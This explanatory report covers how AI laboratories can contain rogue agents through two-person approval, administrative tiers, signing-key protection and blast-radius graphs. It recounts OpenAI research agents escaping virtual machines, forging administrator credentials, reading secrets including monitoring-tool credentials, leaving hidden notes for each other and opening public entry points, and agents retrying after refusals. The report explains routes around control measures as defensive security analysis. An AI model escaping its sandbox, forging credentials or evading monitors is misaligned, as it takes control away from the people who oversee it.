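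Engineers can also build a k-of-n rule into a secret key. In a method cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line's randomly chosen slope is 4. Three people receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7, but a single point is consistent with any secret. To require k people, the method uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

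Splitting a key among several holders suits keys that people rarely need, such as one that decrypts a backup of the weights. When the holders combine their pieces, whoever controls the computer they use gets the entire key and can reuse it for any purpose. Some signature schemes avoid this by letting each holder compute part of a signature without assembling the key. For everyday approvals, separate personal signatures are simpler, and they leave a record of who agreed.

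### How much a second approver adds

If two approvers each wrongly accept 10% of bad requests and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad requests, a tenth of what one approver would accept alone.

Approvers who read the same false summary don't make independent errors. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, and the summary causes both to approve the same 5%. Each must then be wrong about 5.3% of the time (0.05 / 0.95) on the other 95% of bad requests, and if those errors are independent, both are wrong together on about 0.28% of them. The joint error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0028, or about 5.3%. A third approver who reads the same summary would lower it only to about 5.0%, so the laboratory would gain far more by having one approver check the facts another way.

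Agents can also try again after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when refused. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. The approval service should link repeated requests to the run that made them and freeze that run's requests after a few refusals.

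### What people approve in practice

A 10% error rate is optimistic for people who see many prompts, because of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97% for permission prompts and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

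If two such testers judged every request independently, they would both approve about 75% of the dangerous commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in promoting its automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's data also suggest that people look harder at some requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though many of those rejections were probably about the work itself rather than safety.

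Better information helps approvers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Many of the bad requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file into which it has copied the raw invoices. In a cluster, the equivalent might be a results file into which an agent had copied part of the weights.

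| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

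The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range for the adjusted difference includes zero. The volunteers were also unpaid and had nothing at stake. But the table suggests that binding an approval to the exact action isn't enough if the approver can't see where the file came from.

In another experiment, asking people to set rules in advance did not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people who judged actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones they saw, while those who had first written their own policies approved 66.8%. The second group saw only the actions their policies left open, so these figures don't show that writing a policy made people careless. But in an early sample of 94 participants, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less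 overreach overall.

A laboratory can check how carefully its approvers review requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit a request. It also recommends sending them harmless but incorrect requests that the system will block even if an approver accepts them. The paper recommends these checks because an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than it has under the company's policy.

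These tests should send the same planted request to both approvers, because testing them separately cannot reveal shared errors. The security team also needs to run a fairly large number of tests. In 20 tests, either of the joint error rates worked out above would usually produce one double approval or none. In 200 tests, the two rates would produce about 2 and about 11, a difference the team could notice.

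### Which actions a laboratory can cover

If 30,000 agents each made one request a day and two people each spent two minutes on every request, review would take 2,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 250 people. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds per request with the best display. At that speed, review would still take about 550 hours a day, and those volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

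If 50 requests a day each need two approvers for ten minutes, the reviews take about 17 person-hours a day, which a large laboratory can spread over a few dozen people. Multi-party authorization is therefore practical for perhaps one in several hundred of the requests in this example, and the laboratory has to handle the rest with fixed rules and narrow credentials.

Barrett and colleagues suggest classifying access by the damage it could do. They rate the ability to reduce logging, change encryption requirements or restart services as high-risk even on systems that hold only public data, because whoever has it can get round the normal access controls. In an AI cluster, these actions are the strongest candidates:

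| Action | What the request should fix | A way round that the rule must also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The file's hash, the destination and the number of copies | Copying a backup or an unfinished checkpoint |
| Creating an administrator | The account, the exact role and an end date | Adding an account to a group that already has the role |
| Changing network rules | The old rule, the new rule and the zones affected | Changing a shared service that is allowed to forward traffic |
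| Disabling or deleting logs | The log, the period and the reason | Lowering the level of detail until the log is useless |
| Starting a very large job | The program's hash, the number of chips and the running time | Starting many jobs just below the limit |
| Changing the approval rules | The full new rule and list of approvers | Adding an approver whom the requester controls |

Agents have attempted privileged actions by accident. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account before the company's checker blocked it. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Deleting other people's jobs in bulk should probably require approval from more than one person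 too.

Some of these actions are routine and happen too often for people to approve each one. Inference servers, for example, may load weights thousands of times a day. People can instead approve a release once, naming the file and the group of servers, and the storage service can then let those servers load that file until the release expires. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google applies a similar idea to software, checking whether code and configuration meet set standards before they run on its clusters. The check limits what one employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has made a mistake or has lost control of an account.

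### Two-person rules at laboratories and the NSA

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production environments, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for time-limited access. The control Anthropic put in place in 2025 was narrower, covering access to model weights. Separate rules required additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

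OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal tool called AccessManager. GPT-4 suggested a narrow role that would give an employee the access they were looking for, and people checked the suggestion, with multi-party approval if the role's policy required it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights and changes to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the company's safeguards after the July incident, mentions fewer permanent privileges but no new multi-party rule.

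None of these descriptions includes how often approvers refuse. The best public record of how a two-person rule worked over several years comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of classified documents in 2013, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators would need another administrator present to access or move key information. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

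In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA had also not reduced its number of privileged users, and the auditors blamed the lack of a strategy that included a way to measure completion. A year earlier, the agency had told Congress that 34 of its 40 post-Snowden measures were complete.

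The NSA's inspector general found that the two-person controls were still not properly implemented, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness a year later. An AI laboratory has fewer sites, and software can enforce a rule on model-weight storage more uniformly than guards and locks can in thousands of rooms. But the NSA fell short despite a clear motive and a direct order from its head, so an announced rule is weak evidence that the rule works everywhere.

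Cost may explain some of the delay. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, and he prefers to reduce the number of people an organization has to trust. A laboratory can combine two-person control with fewer trusted people by allowing only a few employees to request the most dangerous actions.

### When approvers are not independent

An agent working through an employee's logged-in session can click anything the employee can. If the approval page is open in the same browser, the agent could approve another agent's request. Requiring a touch on a hardware key makes this harder, but a person who touches the key twenty times a day to log in may also touch it to approve a request without reading it. The approval service should therefore let agents submit requests but never approve them, and it should show the full request on a separate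 device before asking for a touch.

Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large company, all the approvers usually work on the same type of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. Google addressed this by having the requester also confirm the action on a locked-down phone. This protects against compromised computers but not against a dishonest employee, so the engineers suggest combining it with a second person's approval.

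Two approvers who ask the same AI assistant to explain a request can both be misled by a false summary, and a rogue agent may have written the text that the assistant summarises. At least one of them should read facts supplied by the target service. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a recorder logs what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. The design's software still missed about 11% of 120 violations in a test, and approvers aren't shown the consequences it misses.

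An AI system could also serve as an extra approver. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker alone missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands, and the checker and human tester together missed 10.4%. The humans caught few of the commands the checker missed, but they were clicking through routine prompts rather than considering one rare request. A checker may also miss the same problems as the agent it checks, particularly if both run on the same model. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

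Two employees who agree to steal the weights can satisfy a two-person rule. Choosing approvers at random makes such collusion harder. Suppose a dishonest engineer has one accomplice among 20 eligible approvers, and the rule requires one approval besides the engineer's own. The plan always works if the engineer can choose the approver, but it works only 5% of the time if the system chooses at random. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees the request.

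Approvers need a safe way to refuse, because they may face coercion or ordinary office pressure. Anthropic lists the coercion of employees among the attacks it considered. Barrett and colleagues worry that an engineer may feel unable to reject a request from a manager standing at the desk. They suggest letting approvers pass a decision to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. A laboratory could also delay the copying of weights by an hour, during which any approver could cancel it from somewhere private.

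### What approval could have stopped in July

Approval rules apply to requests, and the agents in OpenAI's research environment got much of their access without requesting it. They exploited software flaws to obtain their first administrator credentials and to leave their virtual machines, so no approval screen would have appeared. The notes that agents left for each other in May were ordinary file writes, which are too common for people to review.

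CyberScoop reports two decisions by people at OpenAI that a second approver might have changed: letting the run continue after the alert on 27 June, and resuming evaluations on 7 July. If very large jobs had required approval from outside the team, somebody else would have reviewed the restart, which involved tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off. That person might still have approved it, because the repository had just been rebuilt and looked fixed. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

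Two-person approval would have been more likely to stop what the agents did with their access. On 9 July they replaced a trusted container image in the repository's cache. If machines had been set to run only images whose hashes two people had approved, they would have rejected the replacement, even though the agents controlled the repository.

Agents forged an administrator credential on 19 July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. That credential alone would not have met a requirement for hardware signatures from two people, but the agents soon controlled the machine that ran the repository and could have removed any check on it. They also read 956 secrets that day from a separate service. Build software needs some secrets throughout the day, so people could not have approved every read. The service could have required approval only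 for secrets that builds never use, perhaps including the credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The agents also created public entry points to part of the research infrastructure. Opening a cluster to the internet is a rare change with obvious consequences, and two people could have reviewed it in a minute. Requiring their approval would have worked only if a system outside the cluster enforced it, because by then the agents had administrator access inside the cluster.

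## Protecting the systems that enforce the boundaries

Firewalls, narrow credentials and approval rules all depend on other systems to enforce them. A firewall applies whatever rules its administrators load, and a storage service relies on the identity service to confirm who is making a request. An intruder who takes over one of those systems can change what a boundary allows instead of having to break through it.

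These systems form the management plane. Microsoft's guide *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides them into a control plane, which determines who may use what, and a management plane in a narrower sense, which deploys and configures machines and programs. Below both is the data and workload plane, which holds a company's models and other intellectual property. Microsoft warns that an intruder who compromises the control plane can often control everything else indirectly.

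### What each system opens

| System | What an intruder who controls it can do | What that opens next |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Issue credentials in anyone's name | Every system that accepts those credentials |
| Job scheduler | Start programs on the cluster's machines as another user | The data and credentials on those machines |
| Network rules | Connect two zones, or open one to the internet | Services that were safe only because nobody could reach them |
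| Secrets store | Read passwords, tokens and keys | Every system that accepts them, sometimes including the identity service |
| Build system | Change the software that other systems install | Every machine that runs the software |
| Machine firmware | Control a machine from beneath its operating system | Everything on the machine, even after a reinstallation |

These dependencies often form loops. The build system gets its credentials from the secrets store, which checks callers with the identity service. The identity service in turn runs software that the build system produced. An intruder can start at any of the three and reach the other two. According to OpenAI, the secrets its agents read on 19 July included master keys for the package repository they had come from. The agents also held credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and Microsoft lists disabling detection among the things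 an intruder can do with privileged access.

If each of the six systems has an independent 2% chance of being compromised directly in a given year, and an intruder who compromises any one can take over the other five, the chance of losing all six is about 11.4% a year. Making one of them impossible to attack directly would lower that only to 9.6%. If engineers instead made it impossible to use one system to take over another, the chance of losing all six would be negligible.

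*The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025), an article from the security company SpecterOps, restates Elad Shamir's 2024 rule that everything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. SpecterOps says that companies constantly violate this rule. A laboratory would violate it if its identity service installed libraries from a repository that sandboxes could write to, because the service would then be no more secure than the repository.

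### Administrative tiers

Companies can apply the rule by sorting systems and accounts into tiers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with five partner agencies, explains how to do this for Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used system for managing accounts and permissions. Tier 0 contains the servers and accounts that can control the whole network. It includes backup servers, because a backup of Active Directory contains its secrets.

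Tier 0 accounts never expose their credentials to lower-tier systems, and only Tier 0 accounts manage Tier 0 machines. Lower tiers may use a service that a higher tier provides, such as login, but may not control it.

Suppose an engineer who administers the identity service uses their administrator account to log in to a sandbox host and find out why it is slow. An agent with full control of the host may be able to take the engineer's credential and administer the identity service itself. Under a tiered system, the engineer has a second account that works only on sandbox hosts. The hosts also refuse the Tier 0 account used to administer the identity service, so the engineer can't log in with it by mistake.

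Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with planes to cover cloud services, automated programs and AI agents. Its *Enterprise access model* keeps the central rule that a lower plane must not control a higher one, whether through an attack or through abuse of a legitimate process. Agents make such abuse more likely. If a sandboxed agent can file a support ticket, and an agent with administrator rights reads tickets and acts on them, the sandboxed agent has some control over the management plane even though every step is permitted.

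Giving an agent Tier 0 rights also makes the identity service depend on the inference server that generates the agent's steps, since whoever controls that server could control the identity service. The laboratory can protect the server as strictly as the identity service, or it can have the agent propose changes for a person to carry out. The second option is much easier if the laboratory would otherwise have to move a large inference service into Tier 0.

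### Separate management paths and fixed network rules

Administrators need a route to the management plane that agents do not share. NIST's supercomputer guidance recommends a separate management network. Microsoft allows access to its control plane only from privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administration. An engineer who uses an AI agent for everyday work then runs it on a different machine from the one used to change the identity service.

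The management network needs internal boundaries too, because it connects to a small controller inside every machine. An intruder who got from one machine into its controller might reach the controllers of all the others. Switches should let each controller communicate only with the management servers. The controllers and machines should also reject firmware without a valid signature, since malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall.

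Network rules need protection from the workloads they restrict and from those workloads' administrators. After the events of 19 July, OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing entry points from its research environment. Such a ban is strongest when engineers set it in a separate account that ranks above the research account, because even an agent with full administrator rights over a research cluster then has no credential that can lift it.

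The same separation would keep OpenAI's two planned network layers independent, provided that different administrators control them. If the layers shared a secrets store or build system, they would depend on each other again in a way that is easy to overlook.

### Why a stolen signing key is so powerful

An identity service signs each token with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who holds the private key can produce a valid token with any name, permissions and expiry time.

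Short token lifetimes don't stop a forger, who chooses the expiry time. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an Active Directory login ticket normally lasts ten hours, while tickets from a popular forging tool last ten years by default. Services can refuse any token with a lifetime of more than 15 minutes, but the forger can make a new one every 15 minutes. Revoking individual tokens fails for the same reason. Because OpenAI's agents could forge new administrator credentials, they didn't need to leave a hidden program in the repository to keep their access.

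A stolen key may also defeat approval rules. If weight storage accepts a token as proof that two people approved a request, an intruder with the key can forge that token. The Australian guidance describes a similar weakness in multi-factor authentication. Some cloud services rely on the identity system to confirm that a user passed the second check, so an intruder can get in by forging that confirmation. Attackers did this in the SolarWinds campaign, which spread through a software supplier. A cloud service can prevent it by requiring its own second check.

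An attacker who forges a login still cannot produce the hardware-key signatures that the weight storage system checks directly. But the attacker could log in as the administrator who maintains the list of approvers and add new hardware keys to it, so changes to the list must also require signatures from existing approvers.

### Microsoft's stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, covers the best-documented theft of this kind. Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft describes as based in China, forged tokens with a signing key Microsoft had issued in 2016. The group accessed email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, as well as 503 related personal accounts.

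Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automated alert for old keys that were still active, so the 2016 key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys through one service, but had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell them apart, so business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the board's finding that the key and this flaw together gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account".

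The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still couldn't explain how the group had obtained the key when the review ended. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered the question of whether the group had accessed other keys unresolved. A laboratory that didn't know how its key had been stolen could replace it but couldn't be sure the new one was safe.

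### Protecting signing keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key internally, signs data on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the identity service can use the module to sign tokens, but only while they keep that access. With a copied key, they could sign tokens anywhere until services stopped accepting the key. Tokens signed by the module can outlast the intrusion, so services still need to reject tokens with long lifetimes.

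If OpenAI had kept the repository's signing key in a hardware module, the agents that stole it on 13 July could probably still have requested forged tokens, but they could not have left the key for the agents of 19 July.

Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, aims to store signing keys in hardware, replace them quickly and automatically, and have each key sign for fewer systems. A laboratory could give each zone its own key, which would limit a forger with a stolen key to one zone. But the 2023 intrusion shows that this works only if every service rejects keys from other zones.

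Replacing keys automatically limits how long a stolen key is useful. If OpenAI's repository had changed its key daily and accepted the previous one for one more day, the key stolen on 13 July would have been useless by 19 July. The Australian guidance recommends changing Active Directory's central key every 12 months, or after a suspected compromise. A yearly schedule would probably not have helped against agents that used a stolen key within six days.

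Microsoft also wants its systems to detect forged tokens by checking them against stored records. A token forged outside the identity service has no entry in that service's log, so systems can refuse any token that isn't in the log. This check does not catch tokens that an intruder obtains through the identity service, because the service logs them as usual.

### Infrastructure code written by agents

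Engineers often describe a cluster's network rules, permissions and machines in text files, which a program then applies. Anyone who can edit these files can change a boundary without breaking in. As agents write more of a lab's code, they may edit these files as routinely as they fix bugs.

Agents can create security gaps by accident, just as people do. OpenAI warns that these gaps often come from human error, from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone changing a system without realising that it matters for security.

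Suppose the firewall lets every machine labelled "batch" read checkpoint storage, because only training machines used to have that label. An agent tidying up the billing reports then adds the label to all sandbox hosts. The change does not mention the firewall, so a reviewer who knows only the billing system would have no reason to reject it. An agent that takes over a sandbox host can now read the model's weights.

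Laboratories can require a separate review for changes to files that define boundaries, as Anthropic did in 2025 for some of its security infrastructure. The security team owns the files, agents may propose changes but not accept them, and at least one reviewer is a person. If a laboratory accepts 5,000 changes a day and 1% affect these files, two reviewers spending 15 minutes each per change would need a total of 25 hours a day.

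That review would miss the billing label, which is in a different file. To catch it, a program has to calculate which machines can reach which services before and after each of the 5,000 changes, and hold for review any change that opens a path from a sandbox to the weights. The reviewer then sees that sandboxes would gain access to checkpoint storage, which is much easier to judge than a new label. The program can find only the paths in its model of the cluster. Agents must not be able to edit the program or that model.

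The system that applies the files needs similar protection, because it must have permission to change everything they describe. Many companies use one build system both to test proposed code and to deploy accepted code. Tests run code before anyone has reviewed it, so the machines that run them should hold no credentials for changing the cluster. Otherwise an agent can use those credentials during the test, before a reviewer rejects the change.

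### The cloud provider underneath

A laboratory that rents its machines does not control the lowest layer, because the provider owns the buildings, physical network and hardware, and usually runs the virtualisation software. Scott Culp of Microsoft wrote in his "immutable laws" of security that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy.

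In late 2025, a critic of Anthropic applied this reasoning to the weights of its Claude models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres, and all three have a commercial interest in advanced AI. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of them, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to a machine holding the weights, alter the access records and extract the weights from memory. The critic concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking the commitment in its 2025 security standard, which covered corporate spies. The critic thought a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

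One of Anthropic's security leaders replied that the company applied its standard to every cloud environment without exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. Another employee said that the scenario was outside the standard, which excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that few readers would count another company's staff as Anthropic's insiders. The employee then explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He believed that the standard covered provider staff who could reach the machines but lacked that access, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he had not seen all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

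Another reply in the same debate distinguished physical access from access to data. It cited Amazon's Nitro hardware, which Amazon designed to prevent its own staff from reading customers' data, and an outside review by the security company NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that researchers have a long record of defeating such protections when they have physical access to the hardware. Anthropic had itself published a paper on the measures needed to protect models from physical attacks, and the critic believed most data centres had not adopted them.

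The critic's technical argument is stronger than the charge of a broken promise, which depends on an ambiguous definition of insiders. Nitro is good evidence of protection against a curious or dishonest technician, but weaker evidence of protection against a well-equipped team with an executive's backing and plenty of time. Neither side presented evidence about the machines that hold Claude's weights.

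A rogue agent that steals a laboratory's cloud credentials can use the provider's remote controls, even though it has no physical access to the servers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents attached a copy of a machine's disk to a program they controlled. The original machine's file permissions would not necessarily protect such a copy. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving each zone its own cloud account and encrypting disks with keys that the zone's administrators cannot use elsewhere.

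Disk encryption does not protect weights in use, because the chips need the weights in readable form. Some processors and accelerators can encrypt a program's memory and prove to an outside service which software is running. The service then releases the key that decrypts the weights. This keeps the weights from the provider's ordinary administrators, but it relies on the chip's security, which physical attacks may defeat.

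If a cloud provider's own AI agents gained control of its management plane, they could operate beneath the boundaries that a customer's engineers had built. Google, which hosts Claude, was among the companies where METR's pilot found small rogue deployments plausible. A lab that rents machines therefore has to ask what permissions the provider gives its agents.

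## Measuring and testing how far a compromise can spread

A laboratory can have sensible zones, narrow credentials and strict approval rules and still lose most of its cluster through a combination that nobody noticed. To find such combinations, engineers can map the cluster, calculate how far an intruder could get from a given machine, and check the answer by attacking the cluster themselves.

### Drawing the cluster as a graph

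The map is a graph in which machines, credentials and services are points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can take control of B, for example by reaching it and logging in.

Suppose an agent has taken over a sandbox host. On a graph of what each part of the cluster can access, an engineer marks the host and everything its arrows lead to, such as the credentials in its memory and the services that accept them. The engineer repeats this from each newly marked point until there is nothing new to mark. The marked points are the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agent security, describes the same approach, defining the scope of an attack as every resource an agent can access in a graph of permissions.

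*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped how a compromise could spread through an unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines, using records from eight and a half days in March 2007. The map was a graph with about 4.5 million arrows. An arrow led from a machine to the account of each person who had logged in to it, because an intruder on the machine could act in that person's name. Other arrows led from accounts to the groups they belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administered.

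The researchers sampled 1,000 machines as starting points. An intruder starting from any of 981 of them could take over more than 1,000 others. Heat-ray then searched for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces, and proposed the matching changes to logins and permissions. After ten rounds, in which the researchers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, the number of dangerous starting points fell to 41 in a new sample of 1,000. Generating and reviewing the proposals took less than three hours.

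Simpler rules did much worse. Removing administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines left about 500 dangerous starting points, and adding a limit on where powerful accounts could log in still left about 240. An administrator who looks at one group or account at a time can't easily tell which permission connects two large parts of the network. These results come from a graph of one company's office network almost twenty years ago, not from real attacks. A laboratory could apply the same method to its own network, but it shouldn't assume the numbers would be similar.

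A graph of an AI cluster needs arrows that Heat-ray did not have, because agents can influence one another directly or through a shared resource. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a way to find groups of agents whose permissions look reasonable separately but are dangerous in combination. Someone should review each configuration this method flags, but a flag doesn't show that the agents would cooperate or that an attack would work.

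The graph should also connect each system that issues credentials to every service that accepts them, including services the designers didn't intend to accept them. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, point out that services in supposedly separate domains may accept credentials from the same issuer. Microsoft's consumer key created such a path because it also opened business email. A graph drawn from the design documents would not have shown it.

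### Fewer connections, almost the same reach

Companies often measure segmentation by the number of connections it blocks, which can be misleading. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) shows this in the networks of a university and a care organisation. It studies micro-segmentation, which puts a firewall around each group of machines that runs one application.

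| | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections before | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections after | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in permitted connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs of machines with any path between them | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Both networks blocked about 95% of connections, yet an intruder who could move through any permitted connection could still reach nearly everything at the university. Shared management services such as backup, login and name lookup made this possible because they connect to almost every machine.

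In a flat network of 100 machines, each machine can connect to 99 others, which makes 9,900 one-way connections. If engineers block all of them except those to and from one backup server, the number falls by 98%, to 198. Every machine can still reach every other in at most two steps by going through that server.

Segmentation lengthened the average path in both networks from one step to just over two, so an intruder usually had to take over another machine on the way, which takes time and may set off an alarm. Basta and colleagues also combined the university's firewall rules with a scan for software flaws. In that analysis, segmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but the shortest was still two steps long. The overall risk score improved by only about 20% because segmentation had not repaired any of the flaws. The paper reports this small improvement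 even though one of the researchers works for a company that sells micro-segmentation.

Segmentation works better when engineers also make individual machines harder to take over. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) analyses a network in which an intruder could initially compromise more than half of the machines. Combining the two measures greatly reduced that share.

### A cluster of 10,000 machines

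A graph of possible paths treats an unlocked door and a locked one with a weak hinge as the same. To tell them apart, engineers can give each arrow a probability and calculate an average:

expected blast radius = sum over all points of (value × probability that the intruder reaches the point)

Suppose a cluster has 5,000 training machines, 3,000 inference machines and 2,000 research machines, each with a value of 1. An intruder has taken over the research machines. In a flat network, the blast radius is all 10,000 machines.

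Now suppose engineers divide the cluster into three zones, and the intruder has a 10% chance of crossing into the training zone and a separate 10% chance of crossing into the inference zone. The expected blast radius is 2,000 + 0.1 × 8,000 = 2,800.

The laboratory then adds a package repository that all three zones use, and the intruder has a 50% chance of using it to get into both of the other zones. A training or inference machine stays safe only if the intruder fails through both the direct route and the repository, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. The intruder gets in the other 55% of the time, so the expected blast radius is 2,000 + 0.55 × 8,000 = 6,400 machines, and the shared repository has removed half of the benefit of segmentation.

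Finally, suppose the laboratory removes the repository, but the intruder has a separate 2% chance of taking over the management plane and with it the whole cluster. The chance of losing a training or inference machine is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 11.8%, and the expected blast radius is 2,944.

| Cluster | Expected blast radius | Chance of losing all 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 10,000 | 100% |
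| Three zones | 2,800 | 1% |
| Three zones and a shared repository | 6,400 | 50.5% |
| Three zones and a 2% risk to the management plane | 2,944 | About 3% |

The risk to the management plane triples the chance of losing everything but raises the average by only 5%, so a manager who looked only at the average might reasonably ignore it. With ten such compromises a year, all independent, the chance of at least one total loss would rise from about 10% to about 26%. If a single flaw opens both zones together 10% of the time, the chance of total loss is also higher, at 10% instead of 1%, but the average doesn't change. A laboratory should therefore report the chance of the worst outcome next to the average.

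The expected loss also depends on the value assigned to each machine. If a training machine counts as 3 and an inference machine as 5, because they hold model weights, the segmented cluster has a total value of 32,000 and an expected loss of 5,000. The loss falls from 28% of the cluster to about 16% because the zones protect the most valuable machines.

Those values may be too low for the research zone. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques and know-how behind AI systems are spread across source code, documents, messages and experimental systems, and cannot be isolated in a single file as weights can. A laboratory that gives research machines a low value because they hold no weights could overlook the theft of the methods for training its next model.

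### Why the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has measured the 10%, 50% and 2% in this example, and a real laboratory would have trouble doing so. Taipale and Lainio state that their model takes probabilities as inputs and does not estimate them. They used it to choose how to divide services between credential issuers without slowing requests too much. In one test using recorded traffic and measured delays, the best division cut the expected damage by up to 36% compared with a single issuer. But the risks in that test were invented, so the 36% is not an estimate of how much a company would gain.

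Their model also leaves out compromised software suppliers and intruders who move without using credentials. A graph of credentials alone would therefore not have shown the software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) base the probabilities on the type of service. A remote login service gets a high number because an intruder with a valid password can immediately use the machine behind it. A database connection gets a lower one because the intruder usually needs a software flaw as well. Engineers can fill in such a graph from an ordinary network scan, but the numbers are still judgments, and both researchers work for a company that sells segmentation products.

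The method assumes that different routes succeed or fail independently, which Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge may be wrong when an attack relies on one stolen credential. In the cluster with the shared repository, the expected blast radius is 6,400 if the routes are independent, 6,000 if the direct route works only when the repository route does, and 6,800 if the two never work at the same time. The differences are small enough to ignore here, but assuming independence can badly distort the estimated chance of losing everything, as it did when one flaw opened both zones.

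The probabilities also change quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on security at AI companies, says that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. An estimate from last year's penetration test may be far too low for this year's models.

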